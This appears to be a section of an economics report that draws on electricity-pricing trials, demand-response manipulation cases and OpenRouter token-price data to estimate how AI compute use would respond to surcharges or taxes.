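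The disagreement affects how to use an elasticity from these trials. If all four Irish tariffs cut peak use by about 9%, the elasticity was −0.27 for the cheapest, which raised the peak price by 42%, and −0.09 for the most expensive, which raised it by 170%. A modest surcharge that people notice might then produce most of the possible reduction, and increasing it would add little. That would help a provider that wanted a small, quick reduction in use, but a government could not rely on raising a tax until AI use fell far enough.

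The same result can give very different elasticities depending on the formula. Fowlie and colleagues divide the volunteers' 26% cut by a price increase of about 350% and get −0.075. The constant-elasticity formula, which uses logarithms instead of percentage changes, gives −0.2. For a 20% surcharge, the two figures imply cuts of about 1.5% and 3.6%. Jessoe and Rapson, whose elasticities were all smaller than 0.12 in size, warn against reading much into them, because prices rose by several hundred percent and a much smaller increase might have had the same effect.

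### Less use, or use at another time

Households that faced a high price for a few hours could have moved their electricity use to other hours, but mostly they didn't.

In Chicago, the Energy-Smart Pricing Plan tested real-time pricing on households that had volunteered for it. Most paid hourly prices announced the day before, while a randomly chosen group stayed on a flat rate for comparison. Allcott (2011), in *Rethinking real-time electricity pricing*, found that households on hourly prices used less electricity in peak hours and, on average, no more in off-peak hours. Each gained the equivalent of about $10 a year, or 1% to 2% of its electricity spending, which helps explain why so few people seek out such tariffs.

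Jessoe and Rapson found no shifting either. With a day's notice, households with displays also used about 10% less in the two hours before and the two hours after an event. Over the summer, both groups that faced events used less and less electricity in the afternoons and evenings of ordinary days. By the end of August, households with the price alone had cut their use between noon and one o'clock by about 14%. So households without displays did respond to the price, but by gradually changing their habits rather than by reacting to particular events. In Sacramento, customers on the critical-peak plan cut their evening use even on ordinary days, when they paid slightly less than the standard rate.

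Much of the electricity these households saved would probably have gone on cooling and lighting, and a household that lets its house get warm for an afternoon doesn't have to make up all the missed cooling later. AI work is often easier to postpone. A firm with a thousand documents to summarise will still want the summaries if it waits until evening, so hourly prices would probably shift more AI use to other hours, and reduce total use less, than these trials suggest.

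The events were also very short, and Sacramento's critical prices applied for only 36 hours a summer. People may tolerate a hot house for three hours but not for three months, so the response to a permanent price could be weaker. It could also be stronger, because a permanent price gives people a reason to buy a more efficient air conditioner. A trial of one or two summers can't measure much of that investment. For AI developers, investment in better chips and algorithms may be the main response.

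Household trials are a poor guide to how developers would respond in two further ways. First, electricity is a small part of a household's budget, so ignoring its price costs little. A developer that spends billions of dollars on compute will not overlook a price increase, and it can pay people to find savings. For these reasons, it should respond more than a household does. Second, none of these trials put customers in competition with each other, so they provide no evidence about how much of the response would remain if developers were racing each other.

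## Records of power programmes: paid reductions, inflated baselines and data centres

Ordinary power programmes run for years, and some customers don't know they are enrolled, whereas field experiments last a summer or two and their organisers usually make sure customers hear about the new price. Spain made hourly prices the default for households, and researchers found no response to them. Programmes that pay for reductions rely on an estimate of how much power customers would otherwise have used, which customers can manipulate. AI data centres have begun to cut their power use on request, but electricity is such a small part of the cost of running an AI chip that its price has little effect on how much computing they do.

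### Hourly prices by default in Spain

In October 2015, Spain put households that bought electricity from their default supplier on a tariff that follows the wholesale price hour by hour. They could opt out, but about 46% of the population was on the tariff when it began. The grid operator publishes the next day's prices online each evening.

Fabra, Rapson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Elasticity to Real-Time Pricing*, studied hourly meter readings from January 2016 to June 2017 for a random sample of about 21,000 households in Spain. Prices tend to be high when people want a lot of electricity, which can hide any response to price. The researchers therefore used forecasts of the next day's wind generation. A windy forecast lowers the price but hardly affects how much electricity a particular household wants. If households used more on days when the forecast had lowered the price,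 they were probably responding to the price.

On average, households on the hourly tariff didn't respond to price changes. Their estimated average elasticity was between −0.007 and −0.054, depending on the statistical method. Households that had left the tariff paid a price that didn't depend on the wind, yet their estimates covered almost the same range, from −0.003 to −0.058. The small negative estimates are therefore probably a product of the method, and Fabra and colleagues conclude that the true average was zero.

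Most households couldn't have responded because they didn't know about the tariff. In a survey by the Spanish regulator, 77% were unaware of the difference between hourly and other prices, and 64% didn't know which kind of contract they had. One of the two utilities in the study offered an app showing prices and use. Only 9% of its customers opened it, typically once every 16 weeks, and they didn't respond to prices any more than other customers did.

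They also had little to gain. The highest price of the day was on average only 23% above the lowest, partly because about half the price was a fixed network charge. A household that moved all its electricity use to the cheapest hour of each day would have saved €1.91 a month, and one that moved a more realistic 10% would have saved 19 cents. Ignoring the price was sensible, and an AI provider that varied its prices this little could expect its customers to ignore them too.

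*Measuring the impact of time-of-use pricing on electricity consumption* suggests that prices fixed in advance may work better because customers don't need to look them up every day. Spanish households that had chosen a time-of-use rate used 58% of their electricity in the cheap hours, compared with 53% for other households. But some may have chosen the rate because they already used more of their electricity at those times.

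### Wholesale prices in the Texas storm

Electricity price differences in Texas were very large in February 2021. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, the wholesale price averaged $22 per megawatt-hour in 2020. During a severe winter storm that February, it stayed at or near the legal maximum of $9,000 for about 77 hours.

Most Texans had fixed rates and didn't pay this price directly. The exceptions included 29,000 customers of Griddy, a company that charged the wholesale price plus about $10 a month. The Texas Tribune (2021) quoted an energy researcher, Joshua Rhodes, who calculated that a home would pay $290 a day for electricity at the maximum price. The same electricity would have cost about a dollar at the normal price, which he put at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

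These customers knew about the price, and some acted on it. The Dallas Observer's *Texans Faced with Sky-High Energy Bills Following 2021 Winter Storms* reports that one asked the friend staying in his house to turn the heating down to 56°F (13°C), but still faced a rate far above anything he had expected. Griddy urged its customers to switch suppliers, but only 20% managed it in time, according to Fortune (2021). Some received bills of several thousand dollars.

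The storm can't be used to estimate an elasticity, because it wasn't an experiment and many of the same homes lost power. At a constant elasticity of −0.1, a 409-fold price rise would cut use by 45%, but a household heating its home in freezing weather may have no safe way to cut that much. High prices didn't balance supply and demand, and the grid operator had to order blackouts for millions of people.

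The political reaction was also quick. Texas sued Griddy, which later settled with the state over the bills, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. The legislature then banned wholesale-price plans for households. A government that used very high prices to limit AI use might have similar trouble keeping them once ordinary customers received the bills.

### How a paid reduction works

Paying customers to use less avoids frightening bills, but the operator has to estimate how much each customer would otherwise have used. A programme that New England's grid operator ran for large customers from 2005 shows how this works. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes the steps (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates American wholesale electricity markets):

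1. **Baseline.** When a customer joined, the operator averaged its hourly use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over five working days. It then kept updating this average, but left out weekends, holidays and any day on which it had accepted an offer from the customer to cut back.
2. **Offer.** The customer offered to reduce its use the next working day by a certain amount, for a price of at least $50 per megawatt-hour.
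3. **Event.** If the market price was high enough, the operator accepted the offer, and the customer had to reduce its use.
4. **Measured cut.** The operator subtracted the metered use from the baseline. A customer with a baseline of 19 megawatts that used 16 had made a cut of 3.
5. **Payment.** The customer received the market price for each megawatt-hour of that cut, and the operator recovered the cost from other electricity users.

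Suppose a plant normally draws 10 megawatts from the grid and makes the rest of its electricity with its own generator. During the five baseline days it turns the generator down and buys an extra 4 megawatts, so its baseline is 14 megawatts. It then returns to normal and offers a 4-megawatt cut every day. The meter reads 10 megawatts, so the operator pays for a cut the plant never made.

At $50 per megawatt-hour, the plant receives 4 × 11 × 50 = $2,200 a day. The extra electricity during the baseline period costs $11,000 at the same price, so the plant recovers that cost in five days. After six months, or about 130 working days, it has collected $286,000. Its baseline stays at 14 megawatts because the operator leaves out every day on which it accepts the plant's offer.

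A plant that really needs 14 megawatts, and cuts to 10 by stopping a production line, produces the same meter readings. To solve the problem, the operator would have to know what each plant would have done without the payment, and better meters wouldn't show that.

### The paper mills and the gas plant

Two paper mills in Maine did much the same as the plant in the example. One of them, Rumford Paper, used about 95 megawatts and usually generated nearly all of it on site. In July 2007, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), it turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts while the operator was setting the mill's baseline. The replacement electricity cost about $120,000, which the mill expected to earn back within a week. For the next six months it offered a reduction nearly every working day but never made one. Electricity users in New England paid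 $3.3 million, of which the mill received $2.8 million.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue did this on a smaller scale. On each of the five days, it turned its generator down by 3 megawatts shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m. and turned it back up just after 6 p.m. This cost about $10,000, and the mill received $379,000 over six months. The payments stopped in February 2008, when the operator raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour and the mill's offers were no longer below the market price.

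Both mills accepted the facts in their settlements but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. Lincoln had earlier denied deliberately creating a misleading baseline. Rumford's managers had repeatedly asked their adviser, Competitive Energy Services, whether the plan was legitimate. The adviser, which earned a 5% commission on the payments, told them it was. FERC settled with the adviser and its managing member, Richard Silkman, in November 2020, more than 12 years after its investigation began. By then both mills had gone through bankruptcy. Rumford had agreed to penalties and repayments of $12.8 million but paid only $3 million.

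A more recent case involved much more money. Linde runs a plant in Indiana that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and other gases, and can use up to 330 megawatts. The grid operator calculated the plant's baseline from days within the past 45 on which it hadn't accepted a reduction. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) explains that Linde worked out that the best schedule was seven days of heavy use followed by 38 days of lower use, during which it collected payments. Linde had already planned the lower use and didn't change its plans when the operator accepted an offer.

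From 2020, Linde also ran equipment on baseline days only to raise its electricity use, and released the gases it made back into the air. The programme was meant to reduce electricity use, but it was paying Linde to waste it. Linde and the local utility agreed to return $56.2 million, and Linde paid a $10.5 million penalty, again without admitting or denying a violation.

In a simpler case of fraud, FERC found in 2024 that a company called Ketchup Caddy had registered customers for demand response without their knowledge, and fined it $25 million. Operators have since tightened their checks. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025) describes new rules in the grid region that includes Linde's plant. Some customers must now prove in a test that they can make the full reduction they registered, and others that they can cut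 their use to a fixed level. The tests can't show whether a customer would otherwise have been running at full power on the day a reduction is called for.

### How common inflated baselines are

Enforcement cases show that manipulation happens but not how often. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, looked for it among 71 participants in a programme around Philadelphia between January 2010 and August 2011. They estimated each participant's normal electricity use from the weather, the time of day and other information, and compared the estimate with the participant's official baseline. Baselines were systematically too high, and the gap was larger for participants with more experience of the programme.

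They think participants learned to choose which days to offer reductions. In their example, a shipyard uses 100 megawatts on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 for the rest of the week. It offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, so its baseline is set by its use on Monday and Tuesday, and it is paid for a 40-megawatt reduction without changing anything. This is much harder to detect than a factory venting oxygen.

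The evidence is indirect because Chen and Kleit had no data on electricity use outside the events and had to infer normal use. Some of the gap may not be due to cheating. The programme also calculated each baseline from the four highest of the last five eligible days, which raises it even if nobody cheats. But participants received more per reduction under later rules, so the incentive to cheat has probably grown since this period.

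### The economists' objection

Bushnell, Hobbs and Wolak (2009), in *When It Comes to Demand Response, Is FERC Its Own Worst Enemy?*, had already argued that paying for reductions from an official baseline creates two problems. One is moral hazard, where the payment changes behaviour for the worse, as when Linde ran equipment only to raise its baseline. The other is adverse selection, where the customers who join are those whose baselines already overstate their future use. For example, a factory that plans to close a production line next month would have a reason to join. It could earn money without cheating, and the operator would be paying for a reduction that would have happened anyway.

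Bushnell, Hobbs and two other members of a committee that monitors California's electricity market later objected to the amount of the payment too. Their opinion, attached to the *Motion to Lodge of the California Independent System Operator Corporation* (2011), concerns a FERC rule under which customers receive the full wholesale price for using less and also avoid paying for the electricity they don't use.

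A factory that gets 20 cents of value from a kilowatt-hour and pays 11 cents for it gains 9 cents by using it. If the wholesale price is 12 cents, the factory does better by accepting 12 cents not to use it. That reduction wastes 8 cents, because the electricity was worth 20 cents to the factory and would have cost 12 cents to supply. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2016.

They prefer to make customers buy electricity before they can sell it, as any other trader must. The plant that claims to need 14 megawatts would have to buy 14 megawatts in advance. If it then used 10, it could sell the other 4 back, but it would make no profit if the price were the same. Astier and Léautier similarly find in *Demand Response* that a rebate that gives customers no reason to inflate their baselines is equivalent to making them buy their peak electricity at the wholesale price.

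### Paying an AI developer to leave compute unused

A government could try to slow AI development by paying developers not to use some of their compute, but this would probably be harder than paying a paper mill to cut its electricity use. A mill does roughly the same thing every week, so its past use is a fair guide to its future use. A leading AI developer's compute may quadruple in a year, which makes last year's figure useless as a baseline. The government would have to rely on the developer's plans, which the developer keeps private and can change.

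Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips and says it was about to rent another 40,000. If the government pays $2 for each chip-hour the developer gives up, the developer receives about $700 million a year, even if it never intended to rent them. Developers who had already decided to delay a project would be the first to volunteer. If the baseline depended on recent use instead of stated plans, a developer could run worthless training jobs to raise it, much as Linde made oxygen and threw it away.

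A tax avoids this because it applies to the compute a developer actually uses, which is hard to measure but doesn't require anyone to guess what would have happened otherwise. A cap avoids it too. A government that wanted to pay for reductions could pay a developer to stay below a fixed amount of compute, as some power programmes do with factories, but it would still risk paying developers who had no plans to exceed that amount.

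### Data centres that cut their power

AI data centres can reduce their electricity use quickly, at least for a few hours. In May 2025, the company Emerald AI tested its software on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The software slowed or paused jobs that were labelled as able to tolerate more delay. It cut the chips' power use by 25% for three hours during a peak in demand, while keeping the jobs within their agreed limits. The trial was small and used a mixture of jobs chosen for it. A data centre full of urgent customer requests might be able to postpone much less.

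Google has made similar arrangements for its own data centres. In 2024, it reduced the power used by its machine-learning work during three events on the grid of a utility in Omaha, Nebraska. In August 2025, it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to make such reductions when the grid is short of electricity. This appeals to Google partly because a utility can connect a flexible data centre sooner, without waiting for enough new plants and lines to cover every peak.

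In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which applies to sites that use 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power in an emergency. The law also provides for a programme that pays large customers for voluntary reductions.

None of this limits AI very much. If a data centre cut its power by 25% for 50 hours a year, its yearly electricity use would fall by about 0.14%, or less if it made up the delayed work later. Chips tend to slow by a smaller percentage than their power is cut, so the loss of computing would be smaller still. If the agreement lets a developer open a data centre a year early, the extra year of AI computing far exceeds the amount lost to the cuts.

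A data centre may not need to reduce its computing, because many have backup generators and most programmes count turning on a generator as a reduction in demand. The Californian economists noted that preventing this would require on-site inspections, because a meter at the edge of the property shows the same drop whether a generator starts up or a machine switches off.

### Why bitcoin miners respond more

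Bitcoin miners also fill large buildings with chips, but are much more willing to switch them off. In August 2023, Riot Platforms, a mining company in Texas, received $31.7 million in credits for cutting its power use, more than three times the value of the 333 bitcoin it mined that month (roughly $9 million).

Riot made about $24 million of this by buying electricity in advance at a low price and selling it back when prices rose. These sales didn't depend on a baseline, because Riot owned the electricity. Bushnell and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement. Only about $7 million came from demand response programmes.

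A bitcoin miner can decide when to switch off by comparing what its machines earn with what it would save or earn by stopping. If they earn 10 cents of bitcoin per kilowatt-hour, it should switch off when the wholesale price is above $100 per megawatt-hour, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It has no customers waiting for an answer, and it can start again an hour later without losing any work.

### Electricity in the cost of a chip-hour

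On the assumptions used earlier for a tax on data centres, an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. It therefore earns $1.43 per kilowatt-hour, about 14 times as much as the miner's machine.

| Price of electricity per megawatt-hour | Electricity cost of one chip-hour | Compared with the $2 rent |
|---|---|---|
| $22 (Texas average in 2020) | 3 cents | 1.5% |
| $50 | 7 cents | 3.5% |
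| $100 (the miner switches off) | 14 cents | 7% |
| $1,430 | $2.00 | 100% |
| $9,000 (Texas in the 2021 storm) | $12.60 | 630% |

An owner who has already paid for the chips and has customers for them would keep them running until electricity cost about $1,430 per megawatt-hour, 65 times the Texas average in 2020. Owners would pause hardly any of this work for a programme that paid only the miner's $100. They might pause work that could wait, because they would lose only some time, but only if they had idle chips to do it on later.

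Because electricity is a small share of the rent, a lasting rise in its price would also have little effect. Doubling the price from $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour would raise the rent by less than 4%, about as much as the pollution tax on data centres discussed earlier. To raise the rent by 50%, the price would have to reach about $764 per megawatt-hour, more than 15 times its starting level.

Developers still care about electricity prices when they decide where to build. A data centre that draws a gigawatt all year spends $438 million on electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, and a site with cheaper power could save a large part of that. Developers might therefore respond to a local electricity tax by building somewhere else. Older chips rent for less, and electricity makes up more of their cost, so operators would switch them off at lower electricity prices than they would newer chips.

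Access to electricity is worth far more to a data centre than the electricity costs. A chip that earns $2 an hour makes $17,520 if it runs all year, and uses about $613 of electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. A developer therefore has good reason to accept some curtailment in exchange for an earlier connection, even if no realistic electricity price would persuade it to switch off. A grid operator that needs an AI data centre to use less power in an emergency would also do better to make this a condition of connection than to rely on the price. To reduce computing all year, a government would have to restrict connections or charge for compute directly, because a charge on electricity would have to be enormous to have the same effect.

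## How much buyers of AI tokens respond to price

A charge on tokens would affect AI buyers much more directly than a charge on electricity, because they pay for tokens. Three studies estimate how these buyers respond to price. Their estimates imply that a seller that raised its price by 10% would lose between less than 1% and about 10% of its sales. None of the studies shows how much less AI people would use if every seller raised its price at once. The drop in total use would probably be well below the highest estimate, because much of what one seller loses goes to another.

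All three studies use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers buy access to hundreds of models through one account. A customer can switch models by changing a few characters in a program. Customers pay the posted price plus a fee of about 5%. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, so researchers can compare the sales of rival companies.

Its customers are unusual, however. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mostly app developers, many at young companies. Programming makes up about half of their recent use. Firms that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service seem less inclined to switch. In a given month, more than half of them used only one model, and most of the rest used a single model for over 90% of their work.

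### Hosts that sell the same model

Several companies, called hosts, often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. In 2025, some models on OpenRouter had more than 20 hosts. Demirer and colleagues used these price differences to estimate this equation:

log(tokens) = b × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum text length + fixed effects

The coefficient b is the price elasticity. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each day, model or host, which accounts for anything that stays the same within that group. Each of the 32,539 observations is one host's sales of one model on one day.

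| What the fixed effects hold constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on a given day, and lasting differences between its hosts | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate compares models of different quality. Better models tend to cost more and also sell more, which hides part of buyers' response to price. Comparing hosts of the same model removes most of this problem and doubles the estimated elasticity. The margin of error for this second estimate still runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, so a 1% price increase could cut the number of tokens bought by more or less than 1%.

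Suppose one host adds a 50% surcharge. At an elasticity of −1.11, its token sales fall by about 36% (1.5^−1.11 ≈ 0.64). Many of those sales have probably moved to other hosts rather than disappeared, because customers can get the same model there.

OpenRouter's customers can choose a host themselves or let its software choose, and the software takes price into account. The estimate therefore combines people's choices with automatic ones, like an electricity trial in which only some households have automatic thermostats. A firm that buys directly from a developer, without such software, might respond less to price.

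The estimate also leaves out closed models, which usually cost the same wherever they are sold. That is a serious gap for anyone interested in limiting the most capable models, most of which are closed.

### Comparing different models

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) included closed models. It compared each model's total use with the average price customers paid per million tokens, after discounts for text the model had already processed. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06.

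Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but customers used it about 1.5 times as much. Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but customers used it less than a thousandth as much, presumably because it was a much weaker model. These comparisons don't adjust for quality.

Aubakirova and colleagues describe demand as relatively inelastic, but they don't claim to have measured cause and effect. Their figure shows that price explains little about which models people use, but it doesn't show what would happen if a particular model's price rose. The comparison between hosts is much better evidence on that question.

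### Price and capability

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, adjusted for quality by adding benchmark scores. They followed 261 paid model versions from February 2024 to May 2026, which gave them 11,004 weekly observations. A version is a model as its developer released it, with fixed parameters. Their main equation is:

log(version's share ÷ outside share) = 2.74 × capability − 0.69 × log(price) + other features

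The outside share is the share of OpenRouter's tokens that goes to free versions, models without benchmark scores and many small models. Capability is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the paid models differ. A version's elasticity is −0.69 × (1 − its own share), or about −0.7 for the median version, whose share is tiny.

The equation can show how much extra capability is worth. Suppose one version is a standard deviation more capable than another and otherwise the same. The two have equal shares when the better one costs more by a factor of

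e^(2.74/0.69) ≈ 53

The most capable model on the market improves by roughly one standard deviation a year. A factor of 53 would mean that a year's progress matters far more to buyers than any surcharge a government is likely to set.

That factor is probably too high, because 0.69 comes from comparing expensive versions with cheap ones. If the expensive versions are also more reliable or easier to use in ways that benchmarks miss, buyers will look less sensitive to price than they are. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying the eight weeks after DeepSeek released a very cheap model in January 2025. But other sellers hardly changed their prices, and the same method gave a similar estimate for ordinary periods. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method was still measuring the usual difference between expensive and cheap versions.

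Sellers' incentives also give a reason to doubt the figure. If demand for a version had an elasticity of −0.7, its seller could raise the price and take in more money while spending less on compute. A seller that wanted to maximise profit would keep raising the price until the elasticity was larger than 1 in size. Working backwards from estimated profit margins gives a price coefficient of 1.39 to 1.87, instead of 0.69. Evidence from price changes to individual versions suggests 0.87, though that estimate is imprecise.

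| Source of the price coefficient | Coefficient | Price ratio that offsets one standard deviation of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions | 0.69 | 53 |
| Versions' own price changes | 0.87 | 23 |
| Profit margins, each version priced separately | 1.39 | 7 |
| Profit margins, a developer's versions priced together | 1.87 | 4 |

The last column keeps the capability coefficient at 2.74, but a better method might change it too. The margins are also uncertain because they come from open-weight models and because a seller trying to gain customers may charge less than the most profitable price.

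Even the lowest ratio means buyers will pay a lot for a better model. Suppose one seller faces a 100% surcharge and its rivals don't. At a price coefficient of 0.69, the seller could win back its lost share by making its next version 0.17 standard deviations better than it otherwise would be, which is about two months of progress at the frontier. At 1.87, it would need about five and a half months of progress.

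Buyers also take time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual response to a change takes five and a half weeks, because customers have to test a new version and adapt their software to it.

### Moving to another seller or using less

These figures differ partly because they measure different choices. Buyers can easily move to another host of the same model, but it is harder to move to a different model, which may give worse answers. They can make either switch without using less AI.

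Suppose several similar hosts sell the same model, and each would lose 36% of its token sales if it alone added a 50% surcharge. If they all add the surcharge, customers who would have switched hosts have nowhere cheaper to go, so total use falls only by the part of that 36% that customers would have given up altogether.

| Share of the lost tokens that would have moved to another host | Fall in total use if every host adds 50% | Implied elasticity of total use |
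|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −1.11 |
| 50% | 18% | −0.49 |
| 80% | 7% | −0.19 |
| 90% | 4% | −0.09 |

Nobody has measured the share in the first column. Demirer and colleagues say only that total demand must be substantially less elastic than their estimate for individual hosts.

The equation from Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If the price of every paid version rises by the same percentage, their shares relative to one another stay the same, and buyers can switch only to the outside group. The elasticity for all paid versions together is then the price coefficient multiplied by the outside share. That share was 19% in the last quarter of their main data, so the elasticity is −0.13 with a coefficient of 0.69 and −0.36 with a coefficient of 1.87. A 50% surcharge would cut the taxed versions' tokens by 6% to 18%.

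The equation assigns all of those tokens to free or minor models because it divides a fixed total among models. It therefore can't show whether people would use less AI.

Of the three studies, the one by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to measuring that. They checked whether requests use fewer tokens when prices are higher, and got an elasticity of −0.12 with one method and +0.19 with another, so they couldn't tell the direction of the effect. Part of the difficulty is that customers give longer and more complicated jobs to better models, which also cost more.

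### The rebound argument

Some people expect AI use to respond to price far more than any of this suggests. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use because they made coal power cheap enough for new purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies the same argument to computing. Each improvement in chips or algorithms makes tasks cheaper, which gives people a reason to run more of them.

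Economists call this a rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a simulation in which energy efficiency improves by 5%. With a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, energy use falls by 3.5% at first and 2.5% eventually. When the rebound is over 100%, total use rises, as Jevons described.

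Whether a more efficient method raises or lowers total compute use depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. Suppose a new method halves both the compute and the price per task. The number of tasks is multiplied by 2^|e|, so total compute is multiplied by 2^(|e| − 1). At an elasticity of −0.5, compute use falls by 29%. At −1, it stays the same, and at −1.5, it rises by 41%.

Demirer and colleagues think their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run, because even the elasticity for a single host is close to −1 and the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller in magnitude. Evidence from ordinary cloud computing is mixed. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of −1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. More recent estimates for rented computing are mostly between about −0.5 and −0.94, and none of these figures covers compute as a whole.

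The long-run response could still be large. OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year over roughly the same period. If falling prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about −2.9.

That can't be a sound estimate, because much else changed. Models became able to do jobs that no earlier model could do at any price, and OpenRouter attracted new customers. The result also depends heavily on which price is used. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, since many of them moved to better models. Using that price, the same calculation gives −19.

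The evidence from new models is more specific but still weak. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers switched to it almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not at the frontier, seemed to add to total use instead of replacing use of other models. This fits a rebound, though Demirer and colleagues caution that a large new customer arriving at the same time could also explain it.

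A large rebound effect would make a tax on AI more powerful, though people sometimes cite it as a reason why a tax wouldn't work. A large rebound requires demand to respond strongly to price, and demand would presumably respond to price increases as well as cuts. At an elasticity of −1.5, a permanent 50% surcharge would leave use 46% lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with only 18% lower at −0.5.

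*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, addresses the opposite complaint, that a tax would stop people from finding all the new uses that cheaper AI makes possible. It answers that a government could wait to tax AI until it is producing very fast economic growth. That is reasonable if the tax is meant to share the gains, but a tax meant to limit AI use is supposed to discourage new uses, and waiting for very fast growth would mean acting late.

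Even a powerful tax might not reduce use from one year to the next. By the earlier delay formula, a 71% annual fall in prices would offset a 50% surcharge in about four months.

### Buyers who moved to cheaper models in 2026

Businesses became more careful about AI spending in 2026, and many chose cheaper models. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. American firms paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, a fall of 41%. Frontier models' share of use dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, as companies made mid-priced models the default for their staff.

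Some of the fall in the average came from the AI companies' price cuts, which Ramp's figures don't separate from customers' own choices. The lower share for frontier models is clearer evidence that buyers switched to cheaper models. They did so while prices were falling, so they were probably reacting more to the size of their bills than to any price increase.

In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article based on a Financial Times report. Tinder began sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models. The telephone company AT&T, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, already ran about 40% of its AI work on open models and planned to reach 70% within a year.

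Most firms hadn't gone that far. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. PwC's chief AI engineer said that clients often asked about open-weight models but that he didn't yet see them in use at scale (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). AT&T has far more to gain from switching than a small firm does, because testing a new model costs roughly the same however many tokens it later processes.

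These firms were trying to spend less, not to use less AI. Speakers at a September conference said that open models and cheaper releases were helping customers control costs while getting as much or more out of AI (The Information, *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*). A surcharge might similarly lead customers to switch to cheaper models and do the same amount of work.

### How open-weight models limit a surcharge

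Cheaper models also limit how large a surcharge buyers will accept. Suppose a job costs $5 on a closed model and $1 on an open-weight one, and the closed model's better answer is worth an extra $6 to the buyer. The buyer will pay up to $7 for the closed model, a surcharge of 40%. If a new open-weight model, also costing $1, reduces that advantage to $4.50, the buyer will pay at most $5.50, a surcharge of 10%.

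The limit differs from buyer to buyer. *Ways to think about token pricing* points out that some jobs run well on a small, old model on a company's own computers or a phone, while others get better results from the latest and most expensive model. In the equation for model versions, capability has about six times as much effect on buyers' choices in programming as in trivia. If frontier models carried a surcharge, they would therefore lose the simple work first and keep much of the programming.

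Many buyers turn down large savings. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet open-weight models handled only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Either benchmarks miss something important, or buyers worry about privacy, support and reputation. Buyers who already pay more than seven times as much for a closed model may not switch to an open one because of a modest surcharge.

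The price coefficients allow an estimate of how many buyers would switch. If closed models have 75% of tokens and a 50% surcharge applies only to them, their share falls to 69% with a coefficient of 0.69 and to 58% with a coefficient of 1.87. These figures show only the rough size of the effect, because the calculation assumes that all buyers are equally ready to switch, and they aren't.

The limit is also getting tighter. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the most capable model on OpenRouter and the best open-weight one shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. With a price coefficient of 0.69, that lead could offset a price about 20 times as high at the start of the period and less than 5 times as high at the end. With a coefficient of 1.87, the multiple fell from about 3 to 1.8.

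The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price, because customers can always threaten to switch to them. Part of a government surcharge might therefore come out of developers' profits. If developers absorbed half of a 50% surcharge by cutting their own prices, buyers would pay 25% more instead of 50%, and would reduce their use by less.

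A government could extend the charge to companies that host open-weight models, but it would have trouble reaching hosts in other countries. The elasticity of −1.11 is most useful here because it describes buyers choosing between sellers of the same model. If hosts in one country had to add 50% to their prices and foreign hosts didn't, the domestic hosts might lose about a third of their token sales, many of them to foreign hosts. Taxing the customer's payment instead of the host's sale would help, but it would still miss companies that run models on their own chips.

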